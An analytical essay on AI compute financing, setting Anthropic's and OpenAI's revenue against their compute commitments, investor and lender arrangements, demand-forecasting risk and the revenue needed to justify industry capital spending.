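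4. As Anthropic grows, Amazon's stake becomes more valuable. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion on its stakes in private companies, most of it from Anthropic.

Amazon has also agreed to provide a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on in stages as Amazon delivers compute. This lets Anthropic borrow from Amazon at about the time it has to start paying for that compute.

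However, Amazon's $18 billion and the further $15 billion add up to only $33 billion, or 30% of the $110 billion minimum. Anthropic has to raise at least $77 billion from customers or other investors, and probably more, since it had already spent some of Amazon's earlier money when the contract began.

Amazon gets a large cloud customer and a share of any success. Fortune (2026) estimated in June that Amazon's stake was worth between $135 billion and $160 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion, and its stake of about 14% would have been worth about $135 billion at the same valuation. Both companies can still withhold money they have promised but not yet paid. Google has tied another $20 billion to performance targets, so a bad year could reduce what Anthropic receives from Google. Amazon's credit facility is less exposed to weak revenue because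 it depends on Amazon's own deliveries.

Circular deals make the supplier's revenue less useful as evidence of demand. In 2024 Anthropic's revenue was about 16% of its compute bill, so at least 84% of its compute spending came from outside money. A cloud company's sales to Anthropic that year therefore mostly reflected investors' enthusiasm rather than business demand for AI. By 2026 Anthropic earned more than it spent on compute, which made its payments to suppliers much better evidence of demand.

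The developer's own revenue is less affected, unless its investors are also its customers. Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, together provided about 9% of its revenue in 2025. Excluding them, its revenue was still $11.9 billion. Anthropic has not named its largest customers. If the two largest in the first half of 2026 were both investors, excluding all their spending would leave about $13 billion in revenue, still almost half more than the compute bill. Start-up customers may also be paying with venture capital, which is harder to trace and is not listed separately in the accounts.

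### Lenders and leases

Lenders contribute far more than Anthropic's own debt of $6.2 billion, because other companies borrow on its behalf. In one arrangement, called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips. It rents the chips to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Broadcom announced another deal, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus.

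Epoch AI describes about $15.2 billion of loans, from separate lenders, to five companies that are building data centres for the same chips. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying.

The lenders expect fixed payments over several years. They normally cannot demand early repayment while the borrower keeps paying, but they can refuse to fund the next deal or charge more for it. Because Broadcom and Google guarantee so much of the debt, a lender may care more about their finances than about Anthropic's latest quarter. Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for developers with financially strong companies backing them, but the guarantees only move the risk to Broadcom and Google, and a few bad years could make them less willing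 to guarantee the next deal.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion in December 2025. Banks led by Morgan Stanley have also given it a much smaller credit line of $15 billion.

Some suppliers can withdraw their machines. After the first few months of 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic will be able to end their compute contract on 90 days' notice. At full delivery, the contract will cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic would save that money but would have three months to replace a great deal of compute.

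### Profits from other businesses

Google and Meta can pay for frontier models with advertising profits, so they do not need to cover the cost with AI revenue or raise money from new investors each year. The money belongs to shareholders, who presumably expect AI to protect the advertising business or add a new one. Management can cut future spending at any time, but it still has to pay for what it has already ordered.

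Alphabet's operating cash flow, the cash that all its businesses bring in, is large but no longer covers its capital expenditure. By November 2026, the company had reported negative free cash flow, which means it had to use savings or outside money to cover the shortfall.

Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion in the week that Anthropic filed its prospectus. Raising money this way makes Meta more dependent on investors than a company that pays for its data centres entirely from profits. Meta may still have had advertising profits to spend, since a profitable company may borrow to keep more cash in hand.

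Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, only 12% of its operating cash flow. The ratio looks healthy because Amazon, Google and the leasing companies buy most of the machines and Anthropic rents them. Adding the cloud companies' capital expenditure to the developers' compute bills would therefore count much of the same hardware twice, once when a cloud company bought it and again when a developer rented it.

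Alphabet's profits also support Anthropic, through Google's investments and its promise to back Fluidstack's rent. If Alphabet had to save cash, it could spend less on its own models and offer less to Anthropic at the same time.

### How far revenue could have covered the bill

The simplest test is to divide revenue by the compute bill. This gives the largest share that customers could have paid if the developer had no other costs. A stricter test first subtracts everything else the company spends, such as wages, marketing and partner fees:

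share covered after other costs = (compute bill + operating result) ÷ compute bill

| | Revenue ($bn) | Compute bill ($bn) | Revenue ÷ compute | Covered after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.39 | about 2.4 | 16% | nothing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 63% | nothing |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 33.24 | 18.81 | 177% | 93% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | about 17 | about 77% | nothing |

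In 2023 Anthropic's revenue of $41 million covered 7% of all its operating costs. By the stricter test, outside money paid for all of its compute in 2024 and 2025, plus some of its other costs. Leaving out the legal settlement would raise customers' share of the 2025 compute bill to about 10%. In 2026 customers covered 93% of the bill. Also leaving out pay in shares, the donation charges and similar items gives an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion and raises the 2026 share to 122%. The higher figure is more useful for judging what Anthropic could pay in cash, although paying employees in shares still costs the other shareholders something.

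Anthropic's cash balance supports the view that outside money paid for its compute in 2024 and 2025 and that customers have paid for most of it since. By the end of September 2026, the company had used only about $9 billion of the money it had raised, close to the almost $10 billion its compute cost in those two years. The comparison is rough because interest and the timing of payments also affect the cash balance.

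The estimate for OpenAI is much weaker because it uses payments to Microsoft as a stand-in for the compute bill. Some of those payments may have been for other things, and OpenAI also bought compute elsewhere, so the true share could be higher or lower than 77%. The best evidence for earlier years is Friar's finding that OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the cost of a gigawatt stayed the same, revenue would have covered roughly three-quarters of the bill each year. OpenAI earned about $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a third more than it paid Microsoft in all of 2025, but its compute has almost certainly grown too.

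No similar estimate is possible for Google or Meta. Neither publishes separate accounts for its frontier models, and the money AI earns by improving search or advertising appears under those businesses. Their total profits show what they can afford, but not whether AI revenue covers the cost of AI.

Even at Anthropic, revenue from customers may not keep covering the cost of compute. The company's contracts require it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all of it for compute. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue over that period would be about $68 billion. If revenue stopped growing, compute would use up all of it, and Anthropic would have to pay its employees and partners with cash from investors.

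## How companies decide how much compute to order

Compute takes a year or more to arrive, so a developer has to order it for customers it does not have yet. Anthropic attributes its current capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier. Most of the machines it ran in the second quarter of 2026 were therefore ordered between autumn 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, and ten times as much in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

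An order that matched current revenue would have been far too small. If revenue multiplies by g each year and compute takes L years to arrive, then

revenue at delivery = revenue today × g^L

If compute takes 15 months to arrive, a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year will have almost 18 times today's revenue at delivery, compared with about four times if revenue grows threefold a year. A company that orders for tenfold growth and gets threefold will therefore have ordered about four and a half times as much compute as it needs, or about 11 times as much if the lead time is two years.

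When Anthropic ordered compute from Microsoft in November 2025, its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for two years, and its executives had to guess how long that would last. The company had a revenue run rate of about $9 billion and promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. It later raised the minimum to $44.9 billion. When the contract's term began in November 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion. The original order equalled more than three years of revenue when Anthropic signed it, but the larger one equalled less than seven months of revenue when the term began.

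Anthropic had fixed its capacity in advance, so extra customers raised its revenue much faster than its costs. According to Tom's Hardware, the company gives this as a reason why its compute spending fell sharply as a share of sales.

### What a wrong forecast costs

In his interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*), Amodei offered convenient proportions for a company with $10 billion in revenue and a one-year lead time. In his toy model, a developer spends $100 billion on compute, using half for research and half to serve customers who pay $150 billion. Compute therefore costs two-thirds of the developer's planned revenue.

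| Company orders for | Demand grows | Revenue ($bn) | Compute bill ($bn) | Profit or loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth | Tenfold | 100 | 67 | +33 |
| Tenfold growth | Threefold | 30 | 67 | −37 |
| Threefold growth | Threefold | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Threefold growth | Tenfold | 30 | 20 | +10 |

If the company orders for tenfold growth and gets threefold, it loses $37 billion, almost four times its revenue when it signed. Ordering for threefold growth would have made it $10 billion, so the mistake costs it $47 billion. If it orders for threefold growth and demand grows tenfold, it still makes $10 billion, but it turns away customers who would have paid $70 billion and misses $23 billion of profit.

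Ordering too much is thus twice as costly as ordering too little. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the company should order for tenfold growth only if it thought the probability of that growth was above two in three. In general, that threshold equals compute's share of planned revenue. Compute cost Anthropic 48% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, which would make a large order worthwhile at roughly even odds. In early 2025 it cost 251% of sales, so the next year's profit alone could not have justified a larger order under any forecast.

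The table leaves out what the company can do after it discovers its mistake. If it has too little compute, it can use its research machines to serve customers. All $20 billion of compute would then bring in $60 billion, but the company would have no compute left to train its next model. If it has too much, it can use the surplus for research.

The decision also depends on how long the company can wait for demand to grow. Suppose demand triples again in the second year, from 30 to 90. The machines that lost $37 billion in the first year now earn $23 billion. A company with $50 billion in the bank can cover the first-year loss and reach that profit, but a company with $10 billion would have to borrow the difference to survive.

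### Amodei's account of the risk

Amodei worked through the same choice with real figures in February 2026. Anthropic had started the year with about $10 billion in annualised revenue. If that grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because compute contracts run for years, he estimated that ordering enough compute for $1 trillion in annual revenue would cost $5 trillion over five years. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, and a company that had placed such an order would be ruined.

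He therefore chose an order that could support revenue in the hundreds of billions. He accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away, and that demand might still fall short. He was more comfortable with the risk of weak demand because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers, and because its margins leave some room for error. He suspected that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet".

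Amodei thinks a frontier developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it, so it can swing between the two from one year to the next. In most young industries, by contrast, a company invests for years and then becomes profitable for good.

By the autumn it was clear that Anthropic had ordered too little compute. It forecast a run rate of $110 billion for the end of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, and Amodei had considered even tenfold growth too risky to plan for. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic was already running out of compute in late 2025, before the interview, and it limited free use and raised some prices. Amodei said that December that the "cone of uncertainty" around future demand was so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid.

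The $5 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter gives some idea of what it cost to order too little in advance. Such compute currently costs much more than long contracts do, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). A premium of 13% would account for the whole operating loss of $567 million. That loss is small compared with bankruptcy, which supports Amodei's view that ordering too little is safer than ordering too much. The total damage was greater, though, because Anthropic also lost customers and could not run some experiments.

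### Epoch AI's case for a slowdown

Epoch AI argues that this kind of caution will slow the growth of compute, and more so as orders get larger. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousand times more compute would bring in, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors are therefore likely to pay for a smaller expansion, perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund another. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

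Each of these steps also takes longer than the last. Epoch AI measures lead time from the planning of a project to the release of the resulting model, and estimates it as follows.

| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
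| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investment rises ten-thousandfold from the top of this table to the bottom, which is four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises by four to five years. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year per tenfold increase. It estimates that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in about mid-2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

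The delays add up to about five years, even though $1 trillion is less than 100 times $15 billion, because they accumulate with each expansion. If the company expands 2.2-fold at a time, each expansion adds about four months to the lead time. The first of the five expansions then takes four months longer than it used to, the second eight, and the fifth more than twenty.

The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI is not consistent about it. Near the end of its essay, it refers to eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. By the same calculation, eight months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about three and a half years, and four months would delay it by less than two. Epoch AI also expects the slowdown to reach the largest training runs late, because a developer can give them a bigger share of its compute, which could keep training compute growing fivefold a year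 for another year or two.

Anthropic's orders since then allow a partial test.

| Supplier | Signed | Capacity due | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | Over 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Up to 14 months |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | From November 2026 | 12 months |
| SpaceX | May 2026, later enlarged | In full by December 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nscale | August 2026 | Late 2027 | About 15 months |

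The Google dates come from Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* gives the dates for Nscale, a British cloud company that will supply Anthropic with about 460 megawatts of capacity from its West Virginia site. These orders are worth tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI would expect a wait of two to three years for orders of that size, but Anthropic waited about half as long.

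This does not show that anyone has learned to build much faster, because SpaceX's data centres already existed. Muppidi and Huang explain that neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners can deliver sooner because they already have land and power. Some of the waiting took place before Anthropic signed, and a supplier paid for it. As developers use up such sites, they will have to wait the full time it takes to build new ones. Anthropic already expects to wait until sometime between 2028 and 2031 for some of Google's chips.

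Anthropic's orders are harder to reconcile with the idea that investors wait for results before paying for the next step. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, before most of the capacity it had ordered from Google and Microsoft the previous autumn was due. Anthropic was already turning customers away, so it knew there was demand without waiting to see what those machines would earn. If demand had been weaker, it would have had much more reason to wait.

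Epoch AI may still be right that compute growth will slow. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expected more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. OpenAI's compute had tripled in each of the two years to 2025. Epoch AI expects growth to slow from a 2.2-fold trend, which is close to doubling. A first sign of that slowdown would therefore be Anthropic or OpenAI failing to double its compute in 2027 or 2028 despite having the money to do so.

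### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost all of it for data centres and chips. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due in the first year to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

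These figures replace earlier, lower totals. The $518 billion reported in September came from a confidential draft and covered six partners. The later estimates of around $800 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating them as fixed debts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that the new total still excludes $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Most of that is for the Google chips due from 2028.

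The November filing also shows that, after the first year, $377.7 billion falls due in the 39 months to the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic projected revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. At that rate, the payments already promised would take up about 60% of 2028 revenue, close to the two-thirds in Amodei's toy model, and Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before then. Its revenue run rate was $47 billion at the time of the Reuters report, so these contracts make sense only if the forecast is roughly right.

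About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not firm, either because someone has a right to end the contract or because the contract depends on financing, buildings or regulatory approvals that are not yet in place. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, that is firm. Anthropic can leave some of the largest contracts much more easily than others.

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Until | How Anthropic can get out |
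|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | about 161 | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | at least 121.3 | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110 | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 2033 | Serious breach, or capacity that never arrives |
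| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | Serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | 41.3 | 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time |

Only the SpaceX contract would help Anthropic much if customer demand fell, since most of its other rights to exit a contract depend on a supplier's failure. Leaving capacity unused might not save money either, because Anthropic's contract with Google requires it to make up any shortfall in spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* reports similar terms for Amazon.

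### Why a cut comes late and goes deep

Contracts like these keep spending high for a while after demand falls short of expectations. For example, a company might spend $20 billion on compute this year and plan to spend $40 billion next year and $80 billion the year after, then learn that demand will justify only $30 billion and $45 billion in those two years.

| ($bn) | This year | Next year | The year after |
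|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Already under contract | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Justified by the new forecast | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Actual spending | 20 | 40 | 50 |

Without contracts, the company's compute spending would grow by 50% each year. With them, it doubles next year as planned and then grows by only 25%. The company had meant to order another $30 billion for the second year and now orders nothing, so its suppliers lose all the new business they expected, although the company's needs for that year have fallen by less than half. Over the two years, the company also pays $15 billion for compute it would not have bought with better information, which leaves less for later orders.

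Lower demand can speed up research at first. The company has already paid for the machines, so it can use those that customers don't need for experiments and training. According to Amodei, a developer that overestimated demand loses money but trains stronger models. Capability growth could therefore speed up rather than slow down in the year that demand disappoints. Research compute falls later, when the company has stopped ordering and the contracts run out.

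Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive in this situation. It can issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. That would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. The noteholder could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, at the expense of the other shareholders.

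### Spending to keep up with rivals

A company may order more compute than its expected revenue justifies because it is afraid of what a rival will do. Suppose the leading developer will one day own a business worth $2 trillion. An extra $50 billion of compute is worth buying if it raises the chance of becoming that leader by at least 2.5 percentage points. Every rival can make the same calculation, so they may all spend the extra $50 billion and end up with the same chances as before.

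Anthropic's prospectus contains similar reasoning. As thezvi reads it, the company's core plan is to have AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei wrote in September that the industry must slow down, but thezvi notes that Anthropic will not slow its own progress unless the others do. A company can evidently keep spending out of fear even when its chief executive would prefer everyone to spend less.

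A company may also keep investing despite doubts about the returns. In November 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he saw "elements of irrationality" in AI investment and warned that a sharp correction could hurt even the largest technology companies. A year later Alphabet, Google's parent, was signalling that it would keep investing. Pichai's warning makes it less likely that Alphabet was investing simply because it was confident in the returns, though it doesn't prove that rivalry was the reason.

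Companies also order compute because they believe AI will soon transform the economy. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", possibly in 2026 or 2027. Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real one. Amodei rejects ordering on that scale because he could be wrong about the date by a year or two, and the bill would come due first. A strong belief in transformative AI therefore justifies a huge order only if the buyer is also confident about the timing or can afford to wait.

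Amodei also expects three or four companies to share the market, as they do in cloud computing, rather than one company taking all of it. Second place would then be worth a lot, so the extra $50 billion in the example would have to improve a company's chances of coming first by much more to pay off. More research compute also brings diminishing returns. A company that raised research from 50% to 70% of its compute would have only 1.4 times as much for research, and he thinks it might do better to spend that money on customers or engineers.

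Lenders have a more basic reason to object, since they don't share in the winner's profits. A bank that lends at 9% earns 9% whether its customer leads the industry or merely survives. If it would lose everything in a default, it needs about a 92% chance of repayment to break even over one year. A shareholder may be happy to pay for a 2.5-percentage-point better chance of a fortune, but no sensible bank would lend on those terms.

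The terms of the $63 billion Broadcom deal fit this objection. The banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment can be sold, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall below 72.5% of the outstanding amount. Broadcom could owe about $43 billion, so the lenders are relying heavily on its guarantee. They have reason to want it, because fewer customers can use these specialised chips than Nvidia's, so they would be harder to lease to someone else.

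However, Broadcom is competing with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete. Cautious lenders can therefore end up funding the competition between developers, because a chip supplier facing its own competition has taken on much of the risk.

### When supply sets the limit

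For much of 2026, Anthropic could find money more easily than compute. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in September that finding compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" and described a huge shortage of power and labour.

Anthropic's efforts to find compute are better evidence than such statements. The company explored turning old coal plants and factories into data centres, and it bought data centre equipment to speed up construction. The Financial Times reported that in September Anthropic also committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators. In August it signed a $10 billion contract for a data centre in Norway with Volta Infra Holdings, a company founded that January. A buyer would be unlikely to rely on such a new supplier if the established ones had enough to sell, and Amazon and Microsoft had a backlog of orders.

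Adding power is slow even for a customer who can pay. A large data centre needs a grid connection and often new lines or substations. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but paying does not shorten the wait for a connection. In June the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

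Chip production sets a similar limit. Epoch AI notes that TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, made between one and two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. An investment of $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Machines for expanding a factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes four to five years. When Patel asked why Anthropic didn't order far more compute, Amodei answered that $10 trillion worth for mid-2027 "can't be produced".

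Money and supply are hard to separate over a longer period, because a compute shortage partly results from companies' earlier caution in ordering. If Anthropic had been less afraid of bankruptcy in 2025, it would have ordered more compute and had a smaller shortage in 2026. Some of that compute would otherwise have gone to other developers, since suppliers could not have expanded quickly enough to serve everyone. The larger effect on the industry as a whole would have come later, if bigger orders in 2025 had persuaded suppliers to start building more power plants and chip factories.

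## How much revenue the planned spending needs

Like Anthropic, the companies that build data centres are betting that AI revenue will keep growing fast. They are spending about $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. Whether the bet pays off depends on how long the equipment lasts, what it costs to run, what return investors require, and how much of each customer's payment reaches the equipment's owner.

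### The break-even sum

A cloud company that spends K dollars on equipment has to earn the money back over the n years the equipment lasts, plus a yearly return of r on whatever it has not yet earned back. The sum works like a mortgage with equal payments:

yearly charge = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Electricity, repairs and staff come on top. The AI company that rents the compute also has other bills to pay, so its customers have to pay more than the rent:

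revenue from end customers = (yearly charge + running costs) ÷ compute's share of AI companies' revenue

Suppose cloud companies spend $1 trillion in one year, with $700 billion going to chips and other computing equipment and $300 billion to buildings and power supply that last 15 years. Suppose also that running costs are $50 billion a year, AI companies spend half their revenue on compute (Anthropic spent 57% in the first nine months of 2026), and investors want a 10% return. The 10% figure is reasonable because *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that lenders put up more than 85% of a project's cost on average. If lenders provide 85% at 8% interest and shareholders want 20% on the rest, the project has to return 9.8%.

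| Needed each year ($bn) | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for chips and equipment | 281 | 161 |
| Charge for buildings and power | 39 | 39 |
| Running costs | 50 | 50 |
| Revenue for cloud companies | 370 | 250 |
| Revenue from end customers | 740 | 500 |

Changing one assumption at a time in the six-year case shows how much each of them matters.

| Change | Revenue from end customers ($bn a year) | Difference |
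|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | – |
| Chips last three years | 740 | +48% |
| Investors accept 5% | 430 | −13% |
| Investors want 18% | 620 | +24% |
| Running costs double | 600 | +20% |
| Compute takes two-thirds of AI companies' revenue | 375 | −25% |
| Compute takes one-third | 750 | +50% |

The revenue cloud companies need depends most on chip life. Even requiring an 18% return, roughly the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in late November 2026, adds only half as much to it as assuming chips last three years. The amount end customers must spend depends just as much on compute's share of AI companies' revenue as on chip life, but Anthropic's accounts give some idea of that share. Nobody knows yet how long the chips installed in 2026 will rent for a decent price.

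David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, expected AI chips to have short useful lives when he wrote *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. Nvidia's next chip was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, so an older chip would have to rent for half its previous price to compete. He also thought that new cloud companies would keep entering the market and drive rents down towards the cost of running the machines. But rents rose in 2026, by about 30% as of May according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

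A shortage keeps old chips profitable, so the six-year column looks like the better guide for now. But if customers bought less AI than planned, rents would fall and owners would switch off old chips sooner, so they would have less time to earn back what they spent.

### Bain, Cahn and J.P. Morgan

The consultancy Bain (2025) estimated that meeting the demand for compute would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year, which would require $2 trillion in annual revenue. This assumes four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capital expenditure, a ratio Bain based on how much cloud companies can sustainably spend relative to their revenue.

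In September 2023, Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of AI chips a year. In *AI’s $200B Question*, Cahn doubled this to include the energy to run the chips, then doubled it again so that the companies using them could earn a 50% margin. The chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. His July 2026 update, *AI’s $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026), also offers a shortcut, which is to double the $750 billion that hyperscalers were expected to spend on data centres that year, which gives $1.5 trillion.

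J.P. Morgan calculated in November 2025 that earning a 10% return on all the AI investment it expected through 2030 would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity" (Tom's Hardware, *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend, says $650 billion in annual revenue*). It expected that investment to total more than $5 trillion over five years, according to *AI infrastructure demands 650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*.

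To compare these figures, we can calculate the yearly revenue each implies for $1 trillion of capex. Cahn's ratio gives $2 trillion over the chips' lifetime, which we can divide by three or six years, depending on how long they last. Bain's ratio is for companies that spend the same amount every year. If their chips last six years, they have six years' purchases in use at once, and each year's purchases have to bring in a sixth of the annual revenue.

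| Revenue per year for $1 trillion of capex ($bn) | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, cloud companies | 370 | 250 |
| Worked example, end customers | 740 | 500 |
| Cahn, end customers | 667 | 333 |
| Bain, cloud companies | 1,333 | 667 |
| J.P. Morgan | 130 | 130 |

Bain's figure is ten times J.P. Morgan's if chips last three years and five times if they last six years. Cahn's figure is slightly lower than the worked example's, mainly because he doesn't include interest for the years investors wait.

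J.P. Morgan's estimate of $650 billion a year looks too low. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for all other costs. If 70% of the money went into equipment that lasts six years, replacing it would cost almost $600 billion a year. The estimate holds only if the equipment hardly wears out, or if "revenue" means what remains after running costs and replacements.

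Bain's figure is probably too high for this purpose. Cloud companies' revenue also covers software, sales staff and profits, and a company can spend far more than a quarter of its revenue on new equipment for some years during a large expansion. The figure is more useful as a warning that such spending cannot continue indefinitely without much more revenue.

All these estimates quickly became outdated. Bain expected capex of $500 billion a year to cover demand growth to 2030, but capex in 2026 is about twice that. Revenue has also grown far faster than the sceptics had reason to expect. Between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2026, Cahn's estimate of the revenue required by a year's capex rose 7.5-fold, from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate rose 50-fold, from about $2 billion to $105 billion. The required revenue was almost 100 times their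 combined run rate at the start of that period and 14 times at the end.

In dollars, the gap still widened from about $200 billion to $1.4 trillion. But the $1.5 trillion can arrive over several years. The two companies alone were already earning 42% of the $250 billion a year needed over six years, or 21% of the $500 billion a year needed over three. Revenue also has to cover the chips from earlier years, and Cahn puts the total requirement since ChatGPT's launch at roughly $3 trillion.

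The bank Citi came closer on revenue, but its forecast was also too low for 2026. Morningstar's *A 400 billion bonanza* reports Citi's August 2025 forecast that AI sales would grow from $43 billion in 2025 to $780 billion in 2030. At a steady rate, that is growth of almost 80% a year, which would put the whole industry's sales at about $77 billion in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches their third, their combined revenue for the year will be about $83 billion.

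### What companies are expected to spend

Forecasts of capex differ partly because they cover different companies. The bank UBS estimates AI spending by everyone, with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX accounting for 80% of it and neoclouds for about 8%, according to Asianet Newsable. Another UBS count, in The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*, covers only major technology companies. TrendForce, a market research firm, adds up the entire capex of five American and four Chinese cloud companies, so its total includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) gives TrendForce's October figures. Mint reports the analysts' consensus for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and Estrada reports J.P. Morgan's forecast for the hyperscalers.

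| Forecast ($bn) | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, November 2026 | Everyone's, on AI | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| UBS, October 2026 | Major technology companies', on AI | over 600 | over 1,000 | – |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Nine cloud companies', on everything | 957 | over 1,500 | – |
| Consensus, August 2026 | Five US hyperscalers', on everything | about 800 | over 1,000 | – |
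| J.P. Morgan, June 2026 | Hyperscalers', on everything | 650 | over 1,100 | – |

Forecasters have repeatedly raised these numbers. In November 2025, UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?* put AI capex at $571 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. UBS raised its 2026 forecast to $820 billion by mid-2026 and to almost $1 trillion by September. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) forecast $830 billion in May. TrendForce raised that to $887 billion in August, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), and then to $957 billion. Mint reports that analysts have raised their 2027 forecasts for the five hyperscalers by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade.

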